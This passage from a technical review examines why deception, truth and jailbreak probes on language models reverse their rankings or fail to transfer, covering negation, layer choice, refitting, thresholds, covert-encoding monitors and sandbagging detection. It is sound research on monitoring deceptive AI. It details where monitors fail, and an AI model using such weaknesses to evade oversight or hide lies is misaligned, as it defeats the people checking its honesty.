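Coinciding labels make a reversal possible but not inevitable. In one training run, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 on rival trials. In another run, with a different step size and batch size, the same base model learned to lie properly, and the probe scored 0.056. Jayabahu tried to predict which models would produce a reversal from how often they lied and how confident their answers were, but neither quantity ranked the models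 correctly.

### How refitting can create a reversal

Researchers who compare prompts or training checkpoints often fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu shows that refitting alone can produce a reversal. Llama-3.1-8B received 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, with its weights unchanged. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation. But a single probe, fitted under one reference wording and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14.

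For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. When both were tested on the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference is entirely due to the choice of probe, and no check on honest examples could have revealed it.

Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it. Jayabahu also applied a direction from mixed fitting to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Its score fell as low as 0.282 on one Gemma-2-9B model, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. A study of reversals needs frozen probes to test whether an old direction still works and refitted probes to test whether any direction does.

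*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports related evidence from deception probes trained by contrasting honest with dishonest instructions. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training data. This is consistent with probes learning whatever distinguishes the two instructions and responding much less to the facts the model is lying about.

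Probes of this kind carry the label "the instruction was deceptive", which is not quite the same as "the model lied". When half of the trials carry each instruction, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie, Jayabahu gives the share of trials on which the two labels agree as

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the model's lying rate under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785 and about a fifth of the trials could tell the labels apart. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time. Its γ was 1, and no test on those trials could show which of the two labels a probe had learned. Calculating γ requires only the model's answers, so a developer can do it before training any probe.

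The game covers one task with single-token replies, so it is very different from the conditions a deployed monitor would face. The mixed probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with 350 for the ally-trained probe, and Jayabahu did not test the two with equal numbers. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, but the experiment does not measure how much of the improvement came from separating them rather than from the extra examples.

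The most serious limit is that the bit is written in the prompt, so a direction that recovers it perfectly may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. Such a direction would not help monitor claims whose truth nobody has written down. The version in which the model must infer the bit partly addresses this concern, because the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and only later rose to 1.000, so it was probably not detecting a copied token. The ally-trained probe fell to 0.374 on that model and 0.285 on Qwen2.5-14B. But these models lied to rivals on only 55% and 64% of trials, respectively, and three attempts to train a reliable liar on this version failed.

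### The same confusion in published lie detectors

Jayabahu does not claim that coinciding labels caused any of the reversals other researchers have reported. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team rebuilt published probes for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on data in which the true answer and the obedient answer differ. In one test, the model receives a simple sum and a formatting rule, such as answering in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the rule by using round brackets, and the wrong answer follows it. A good probe should rank the correct answers as more truthful.

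Eight of nine probes (counting two versions of one design) ranked the test examples backwards, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on roleplaying scenarios had the highest AUROC of the eight. Reversal is therefore not limited to small models, since it also occurs in a 70-billion-parameter model when truth and compliance conflict in the test data.

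The ninth probe scored 0.956 after its developers had reversed its direction based on earlier results. It scored 0.000 on another of the tests, so its high score is hardly due to detecting truth.

A detector's polarity probably reverses because false statements in ordinary training data usually also break an instruction, since developers train chat models to be honest. To separate the two, von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each reply by whether it was factually correct. Their probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test. The nearest earlier design, which lacked those questions and one of the three topics, scored 0.105.

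A perfect score on that test is unsurprising because the new training data break the same link that the test breaks. A better check used 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and placed a true and a false reply under the same character prompt. The new probe scored 0.976 and the nearest earlier design scored 0.885. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" scored 0.328.

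That last probe also shows that the list of hidden labels is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, it scored almost perfectly in the compliance test and in two similar tests, which separated truth from how probable a reply is and from what a character privately believes. It still scored 0.171 with the 15 characters. Some other property must have correlated with truth in its training data, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know which.

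### Negation

Probes that classify statements as true or false provided an early and unusually clear example of reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that these probes may fail on negated statements. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" could misclassify sentences containing the word "not".

Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France, as well as whether a statement is true. A close association usually means that an affirmative statement is true, but "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the association is just as close. They found the same pattern in the probabilities LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities, which had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Association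 therefore has the same role here as the format feature in the worked example.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions. The activation of a statement is roughly

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the *general truth direction*, along which true statements always lie on the same side. The vector t_P is the *polarity-dependent direction*, along which true and false swap places under negation. (Polarity in this name refers to the sentence, affirmative or negated, and not to the sign of a detector's score.)

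The model predicts exactly when a reversal should happen. The gap between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Take a probe whose w is the gap between the class means, which is how Marks and Tegmark build theirs, and train it on affirmative sentences only. On negated sentences,

w·δ is proportional to (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

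The probe reverses its ranking if t_P is longer than t_G, ranks correctly if t_G is longer, and performs at chance if they are the same length. Training on both kinds of sentence cancels t_P and leaves the general direction, t_G.

#### When the general direction appears

Which vector is longer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

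The lengths of the two vectors change as the formula implies. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false affirmative statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were then at right angles, and finally they aligned.

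Bürger and colleagues had worked at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction picture as one stage of a transition rather than a permanent property of the model. A developer can't predict the reversal from accuracy on the source data, because probes at layer 5 and layer 20 both perform very well on affirmative statements.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues compared models instead of layers in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). For each of six topics, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested the probes on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

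| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, because even simple linear probes generalize to negated statements in the more capable models. In their view, the weaker models have no consistent truth direction. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements supports the idea that scale matters. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements was reversed between the two kinds, while in the 70B version it was the same for both.

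The layer results complicate this conclusion. Bao and colleagues read each model at one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where t_P and t_G are about equal, so a detector would be expected to succeed on some topics and not others. A deeper layer might have given that model a better result. Capability and layer probably both matter, since a more capable model may complete the transition at an earlier relative depth, but the experiment does not separate them. The count also treats an AUROC of 0.49 and one of 0.01 as the same failure, although only the second is a reversal.

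The general direction can be very stable when developers train on both affirmative and negated statements and read a late layer. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3-32B at layer 49, using statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. It separated true from false statements perfectly within the affirmative group and within the negated group. The researchers then applied the same direction, unchanged, to 15 models, and its AUROC on 200 new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00 after fine-tuning. But at a 1% false positive rate, the median true positive rate was only 50%.

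Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements corrects for negation but not for the confusion with compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues tested two such probes, which scored 0.070 and 0.105 in the formatting test, among the clearest reversals in the study. Each remedy corrects only for the second feature that it varies.

Not every failure of a truth probe involves a change of sign. Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on statements that require a count over two cities and tested them on counts over five. The AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists, so the probes ranked statements less accurately but did not reverse the ranking.

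### Where the probe reads the model

The sign can also depend on when the probe takes its reading. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) monitor AI agents for covert encoding, in which a malicious instruction causes an agent to disguise confidential data in its output. They trained a linear probe on activations from the tokens a model generates, so that a high score indicated covert encoding. They then applied the same probe to the last token of the input, before the model had written anything.

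They tested both readings on 126 scenarios with Qwen2.5-7B, of which 81 were attacks and 45 were legitimate tasks. During generation, attacks tended to score higher, as intended, with an AUROC of 0.677. Before generation, the attacks averaged 0.11 and the legitimate tasks 0.62. With the spreads that the authors report (0.118 and 0.315), the formula for normally distributed scores predicts an AUROC of

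Φ((0.11 − 0.62)/√(0.118² + 0.315²)) ≈ 0.06.

The detector's measured AUROC was 0.087. Revankar and colleagues reversed the sign of its scores, which raised the AUROC to 0.913. At a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate tasks, the reversed detector caught 60 of the 81 attacks.

They state that they did not predict the reversal but found it in the data. Their significance tests are convincing, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of the labels produced so large a gap. But the tests establish only that the sign is negative on these 126 scenarios, which are also where they got the idea of reversing it. The tests don't show whether it would be negative for other agents and other attacks, and the authors call for a replication on a new model family.

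#### Does the sign follow the method or the malice?

Revankar and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the model will carry out the task. If it will do the encoding itself, they argue, the direction is already active at the last input token. If it will hand the work to a tool, it does little encoding internally and the score is low.

Their own numbers fit this explanation poorly. It predicts high scores for the 38 attacks, out of 81, in which the model was supposed to do the encoding itself. But the 81 attacks averaged 0.11, so even if the other 43 had all scored 0, these 38 would have averaged only about 0.24, far below the 0.62 of the legitimate tasks. The legitimate tasks are largely ordinary tool use, which the explanation predicts should score low.

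A second experiment, with 20 malicious and 20 harmless requests, does not settle the question because both groups involve tool use, but it does show that a probe can separate groups by an incidental difference in wording. New probes trained at each layer separated the groups perfectly even at the embedding layer, where an activation depends only on the token itself. The malicious and harmless prompts had no final tokens in common, so a probe could tell them apart by that token alone. When Revankar and colleagues gave every prompt the same ending, the AUROC at the embedding layer fell to 0.500. At later layers it averaged 0.977, even when they also put the same block of credentials in both groups.

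Those later layers therefore hold information about which requests are malicious. But each of these probes learned its own direction and sign from the labels, so their success does not explain why the original encoding direction changes sign. The evidence supports only the claim that the same weights, on the same model and scenarios, rank attacks above legitimate tasks at one position and below them at another.

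#### What a high score means in different models

The meaning of a high score also varied with the model. Revankar and colleagues collected 46 harmless requests that involve encoding, such as explaining how a standard format works. The monitor falsely flagged none of them with Qwen2.5-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and all of them with Phi-3.5. The Phi-3.5 probe had achieved a perfect AUROC in an earlier test against unrelated text.

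A high score apparently meant covert encoding in one model and any encoding in another. This difference is not a reversal, and a false positive rate alone cannot show whether the ranking has failed. Mistral-7B's false positive rate fell below 5% once the team added 200 harmless encoding examples to the calibration data, which suggests that the main problem was its threshold. The team concludes that in Phi-3.5 the two kinds of request occupy the same region and no linear probe could separate them. Their evidence is a plot of the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, and such a plot can easily miss a direction that separates the classes.

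### Observations that tell the causes apart

Investigators cannot identify the cause of a low AUROC from the score alone. They need labelled target cases that also record the suspected second property, and they have to vary that property while keeping the true label fixed.

If the reversal appeared after refitting, the easiest check is to score the same cases with a single frozen probe. If the frozen probe keeps its polarity, as in Jayabahu's comparison (0.986 frozen, 0.080 refitted), the activations still support the right ranking and the refitted probe is relying on something else.

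Crossing the two properties reveals whether a probe is tracking a coinciding label. For compliance, this means collecting both true and false replies that follow an instruction, and both true and false replies that break it. If compliant replies score higher than noncompliant ones among both the true and the false replies, the probe is tracking compliance. The formatting test of von Klinski and colleagues contains only two of the four combinations, so it can reveal a reversal but cannot measure how much each property contributes to the score.

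Jayabahu's game has a similar gap. If the model always gives the prescribed answer, its trials cannot distinguish a probe that tracks the rules of the game from one that tracks the answer the model is about to give. Only the model's errors can separate the two, and they may be rare. If two labels agree on a share γ of trials, collecting n disagreements takes about n/(1 − γ) trials. Collecting 25 takes about 500 trials when the labels agree 95% of the time and about 2,500 when they agree 99%.

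Computing the AUROC separately for affirmative and negated statements at every layer tests whether negation causes the reversal. Layer depth helps distinguish the two causes because they have opposite patterns across layers in the models studied so far. The negation reversal appears in the early layers and fades by the middle of the network. In Jayabahu's game, ally-trained probes rank rival trials perfectly at earlier layers and reverse only later. The roleplaying probe that ranked sandbagging backwards on Llama-3.1-8B also read an earlier layer than the similar probe that did not. However, neither test varied negation, and other settings differed too.

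The effect of position is the easiest to isolate, because an investigator can keep the text and labels fixed and change only where the frozen probe reads. Testing Revankar and colleagues' explanation would require malicious and harmless requests, each in two versions, one that the model completes itself and one that it passes to a tool. If the method of completion determines the sign, harmless requests passed to a tool should score as low as the attacks, and the inverted monitor would flag them all.

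## Training detectors so that their polarity holds

A frozen probe keeps its polarity in a new domain as long as w·δ stays positive there. Without labelled target data, a developer cannot compute δ, so the weights have to give the right sign for gaps between harmful and harmless cases that nobody has measured. Mixed fitting did this in Jayabahu's game, but only because the experimenter knew which second label to vary. The second feature is usually unknown for a real detector. Developers have tried to guard against it by varying the training data, limiting the dimensions a probe can use, training on lies the monitored model wrote itself, and building a separate probe for each kind of deception.

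### Varying the style of the training data

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested linear deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when Kumar changed the style of the text in eight ways. Adding styled examples to the training data raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4B and 27B models. Kumar concludes that overly narrow training data caused the collapse and also made larger models appear to do worse.

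The earlier example with a harm feature and a format feature helps explain how much variety is enough. A standard linear fit weights each feature by the difference between its class means, divided by its within-class variance. Suppose the format difference is 2 in half of the training data and 0 in the other half. The average difference is then 1, and mixing the halves raises the variance to 1.25, so format gets a weight of 0.8.

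| Format difference in the training data | Weights (harm, format) | AUROC where the difference is 2 | AUROC where it is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 2 in one half, 0 in the other | (1, 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 2 in one half, −2 in the other | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Weakening the correlation between format and harm in the training data makes the reversal milder but does not prevent it. In this example, the probe avoids the reversal only when the training data also include examples with the opposite correlation. That probe has the lowest AUROC of the three on the original data, so a developer who chose by that score would reject it.

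Kumar showed recovery on new styles, but a new dataset can differ in much more than style. Kumar attributes the very low AUROCs between datasets to the geometry of the representations, not to a poor choice of layer.

### Adding more kinds of lie

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, measured how well probes transferred between six datasets for Llama-3.3-70B. Five came from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that the tested models wrote. Probes trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below 0.5. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the mean to 0.850. The hardest test was a knowledge-denial set, in which the model falsely claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question. Without that set, the two means were 0.758 and 0.915.

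Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" comes after the model's first reply, and the label records whether the answer to the follow-up is false. The team included all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first reply with an honest or deceptive follow-up, so that a detector could not predict the label from the word "yes" or from an earlier lie.

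To monitor an agent, the team inserts a follow-up question after each step and scores the transcript twice, once with "No" as the agent's answer and once with "Yes". The detector's output is the difference between the two scores. Anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally, such as its topic, cancels out.

The team tested these probes on SHADE-Arena, where some agents are instructed to carry out a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions as text. Performance was still improving at 153,000 training examples. Every smaller training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the improvement reflects more examples rather than more variety. Goyal and colleagues, however, found that more examples of one type of lie made transfer slightly worse. Extra data may help only when it is already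 varied, although the two studies also used different models and probes.

Most of the probes were not strictly linear. On Kimi K3, simple linear probes averaged over six layers scored 0.89, while two designs that combine layers and tokens scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, report the main evidence against relying on varied training data. They elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. On the lie types included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. When they trained on half of the types and tested on the other half, the AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, and combining more datasets did not help. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

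These detectors are fine-tuned language models, not probes, so the result does not directly contradict the other two. The labels are also uncertain, because a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some labels marked agreement with the user, or a change of role, rather than lying. A detector could learn to recognize one of these instead of lying, score 0.95 on the same type of data and still fail elsewhere.

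Detectors in all three studies were weak on claims of inability. Hopkins and colleagues found sandbagging almost impossible to detect with detectors trained on other types of lie. Al Zami and colleagues had the most trouble with denials of knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, and the AUROC was lowest, at 0.63, for one that sandbags in mathematics. They argue that this model may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example of the behaviour. The AUROC was 0.93 after it saw one.

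Transfer between claims of inability did work in one case, where detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained on a model's false claims that it could not do ASCII tasks also detected deliberately bad chess. Varied training data seem to help most when some of the data closely resemble the target.

### Restricting the probe to fewer dimensions

A probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred training examples can find many features that happen to separate the classes. Yoo and Skapars tried to remove the misleading ones by selecting from the first 100 principal components of the roleplaying data.

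Probes that used all the activations had AUROCs of 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm that it had not traded on inside information, 0.706 when it reported on its trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on target labels with the same 100 components scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The components therefore held enough information, but the probes trained on roleplaying had learned the wrong weights.

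The trial-and-error selection is an *oracle*, a procedure that uses information a deployer would not have. Starting with no components, it repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on labelled target data, and stopped when the gain fell below 0.001. It selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target.

The second method used no target data. GPT-5-mini looked at the training examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the team kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

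| Components | Target labels used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by GPT-5-mini | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by the oracle | To select components | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to the oracle on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The ordinary probe already did so well on the third target that the comparison means little there. Keeping the components with the most variance did far worse than the oracle on the two harder targets. The method needs few resources and is worth testing, but the evidence covers one model and one small source dataset of 59 honest and 172 deceptive replies.

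Al Zami and colleagues derived a deception detector without using any labelled lies. They asked a model to play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the direction for detecting deception. On Llama-3.3-70B, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, against 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. On Qwen2.5-72B it did worse than those probes, 0.453 against 0.559, and it ranked the knowledge-denial set backwards, with an AUROC of 0.187.

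Even the success on Llama depended partly on the wording of the replies. After an earlier version failed on the knowledge-denial set, the team added characters who deny what they know. The new direction scored 0.912 on that set, but only 0.721 when every lie and every honest reply was the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Random directions reached 0.733 on those replies.

More variety then made this detector slightly worse. Increasing the number of questions put to the characters from 30 to 150 lowered the mean AUROC from 0.899 to 0.881. Most of the fall on the knowledge-denial set came from questions that an honest character truthfully answered with "I don't know". Those answers weakened the link between denial and deception, which had accounted for much of the detector's performance on this set.

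### Training on the model's own lies

Many probes are trained on *off-policy* text, which the monitored model processes but did not write. This text often contains an instruction to be deceptive but no lie by the model. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the model's actual lies. They still separated the instructions when Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies.

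An obvious remedy is to train the detector on the model's own lies, or *on-policy* data. Al Zami and colleagues compared a probe trained on contrasting instructions with one trained on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies. The first had a mean AUROC of 0.778 over the five Liars' Bench datasets, and the second 0.878. The two training sets also differ in topic and in why the model lies, so using the model's own replies may not explain the whole gain.

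The choice of layer had larger effects on individual datasets. These are the AUROCs of two probes trained in the same way on contrasting instructions:

| Test set | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to win a game | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to avoid harm | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.971 |

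Moving the probe to layer 40 corrects two reversals but creates another. A developer who had labels only for the knowledge-denial set would choose layer 40, where the probe ranks insider trading backwards. The layer-40 probe would not have been a useful alarm for knowledge denial either, because it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares training data by authorship more directly, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One detector was trained on the model's own replies and another on a fixed dataset. Both separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely detected lies the model told without instruction.

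Those spontaneous lies made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive test replies for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B model. A detector that ranked instructed lies perfectly and spontaneous lies at chance would still have an overall AUROC of 0.95 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. Developers need a separate AUROC for spontaneous lies because those are the most important lies for a monitor to catch.

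The two large studies of variety also suggest that the kind of lie in the training data matters more than its source. Hopkins and colleagues trained their detectors mostly on lies that open models had generated in the experiments, and the detectors transferred poorly. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues transferred well, even though the training data were entirely off-policy for most of the models they monitored.

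### A separate probe for each kind of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends giving up on a universal detector. The team wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a Gemma-2-9B probe on each. Across ten test sets, the probe trained on the standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, but choosing it required 150 labelled examples from three of the test sets. Picking the best specialised probe for each test set gave a mean of 0.797.

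A specialised probe can correct a reversal. On a dataset in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374 and the pressure probe 0.697. The model tells many of these lies while playing a spokesperson whose role calls for them. The team suggests that the standard probe scores a truthful answer as deceptive when the role requires a lie. This resembles the confusion between truth and compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found.

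The mean of 0.797 is optimistic because the team chose and scored the winning probes on the same data. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. The choice is therefore fairly stable, but choosing this way requires target labels.

A developer who knows the kind of deception in advance can skip that step. The team tested this with synthetic data, instructing the model to use a particular kind of deception each time. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds and was among the top three for 8. With real attackers and misbehaving models, developers aren't told which kind to expect. The test instructions also resembled the training instructions in meaning, though not in wording.

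Running all 16 probes avoids having to choose among them but raises the false alarm rate. If each probe flags 1% of harmless cases independently, together they flag 15%. Keeping the total at 1% means allowing each probe only 0.06%. For the normally distributed scores used earlier, with class means 2 standard deviations apart, the matching probe would then detect 11% of harmful cases instead of 37%. The actual drop in detection would be smaller because many of the 16 probes give similar scores, but that similarity also reduces the benefit of having so many.

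### Is there a single direction to find?

These experiments support two explanations of why detectors fail to transfer. The training data may be too narrow, in which case better data should produce a direction that works everywhere. Or different kinds of deception may have no direction in common, and then no amount of data will produce a universal linear probe.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested both ideas on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others but were close to chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In the first kind, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest,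 so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Probes trained on this second kind ranked true and false statements of the five ordinary types backwards, at about 0.28.

Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. A common direction therefore existed, but training on one domain had failed to find it. Other directions worked in one domain and were near chance in the rest. A probe trained on one domain can end up with a mixture of general and domain-specific directions.

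This is good evidence that a common direction can exist even when transfer is poor. It is weaker evidence that a developer can find one in advance, because the joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain in the test. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

The evidence against a single direction is also limited. Kumar rejects the idea because one dimension gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. This is evidence against one simple axis that holds the whole signal, but it doesn't settle whether one set of weights can combine many weak features. A linear probe's weight vector is always a single direction, however many dimensions it draws on, and Kumar's linear probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares probes that each learned from one instruction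 pair, so its modest "universal" result provides little evidence about a probe trained on all the pairs together.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes. For a source probe with weights a, a probe b trained on the target, and the covariance matrix Σ of the target activations, they compute a weighted cosine,

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

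This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is probably because the standard linear classifier for the target has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and substituting these for b turns aᵀΣb into a multiple of a·δ, which sets the polarity. Al Zami and colleagues found a weaker relationship for their role-play directions (67% against 41%) and also point out that, with a near-perfect target probe, the measure is close to the detector's own effect size. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, so developers can use it to explain a reversal but not to predict one when they have no labels.

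## What new inputs do to a fixed threshold

A probe's builders set its alarm threshold on one collection of harmless prompts. On new inputs, that threshold can produce far too many alarms or almost none, even if the probe still ranks those inputs correctly and the monitored model hasn't changed.

Suppose harmless source scores follow N(0,1) and harmless target scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d. The false positive rate on the target is then

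1 − Φ((T − m)/d).

A 5% false-positive rate on the source requires T = 1.645. If new users' harmless prompts score half a standard deviation higher on average, the rate rises to 12.6%. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, the rate rises to 13.6%, and a deployer who compares only average scores would miss the change. The same half-standard-deviation rise in the average has a larger relative effect at stricter thresholds, multiplying a 5% rate by 2.5 and a 1% rate by 3.4.

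### Curated prompts and real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They tested four detectors that use model internals and one that uses only how improbable the text is, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each detector and model, they used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied that threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot use.

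Depending on the model, a linear probe flagged 12–20% of the ToxicChat prompts and 15–26% of the WildChat prompts. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations at each layer with stored harmless and malicious examples, flagged 11.6–27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 flagged more than 5% of the WildChat prompts.

The false positive rates are high because the Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe this is partly circular, because other Dolly prompts had served as their harmless training or reference examples. Sample size does not explain the high rates. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false positive rates than calibrating it on Dolly. A handful of suspicious prompts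 does not explain them either, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but the linear probe's average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The same probe had detected more attacks before recalibration because its threshold flagged three to four times as many harmless prompts as intended. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

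### The oracle-threshold test

Setting a new threshold takes much less work than training a new probe, so a deployer needs to know whether a new threshold would be enough. In the *oracle-threshold test*, the tester keeps the probe's direction and uses labelled target cases to pick the threshold that catches as many harmful cases as possible within the false alarm budget. A second probe, trained on target data, shows what is achievable at the same budget. If detection recovers with the new threshold, the old threshold was the problem. If detection stays low while the target-trained probe does well, the problem was the direction.

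Choosing a threshold on the test labels gives an upper limit on performance here, although it would normally be cheating. No threshold that a deployer chooses without those labels can do better on the same cases, and neither can any strictly increasing recalibration of the scores.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues ran this test on models that take an image together with a request (*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, 2026). Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if the food is spoiled. They trained linear probes on image activations at four depths of two models, using one of two public benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench. They then applied each probe to the other benchmark with its 5% threshold unchanged.

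The ranges in the table cover the four depths, and the oracle column is an average over them. The last column is for a single probe per row, tested on images that were not in its training data.

| Model and target | AUROC after transfer | False positives, old threshold | Detection, oracle threshold | Detection, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 0.53–0.67 | 57–79% | 11% | 41% |
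| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 0.55–0.61 | 2–6% | 15% | 30% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 0.49–0.56 | 55–67% | 7% | 35% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 0.48–0.54 | 2–14% | 8% | 40% |

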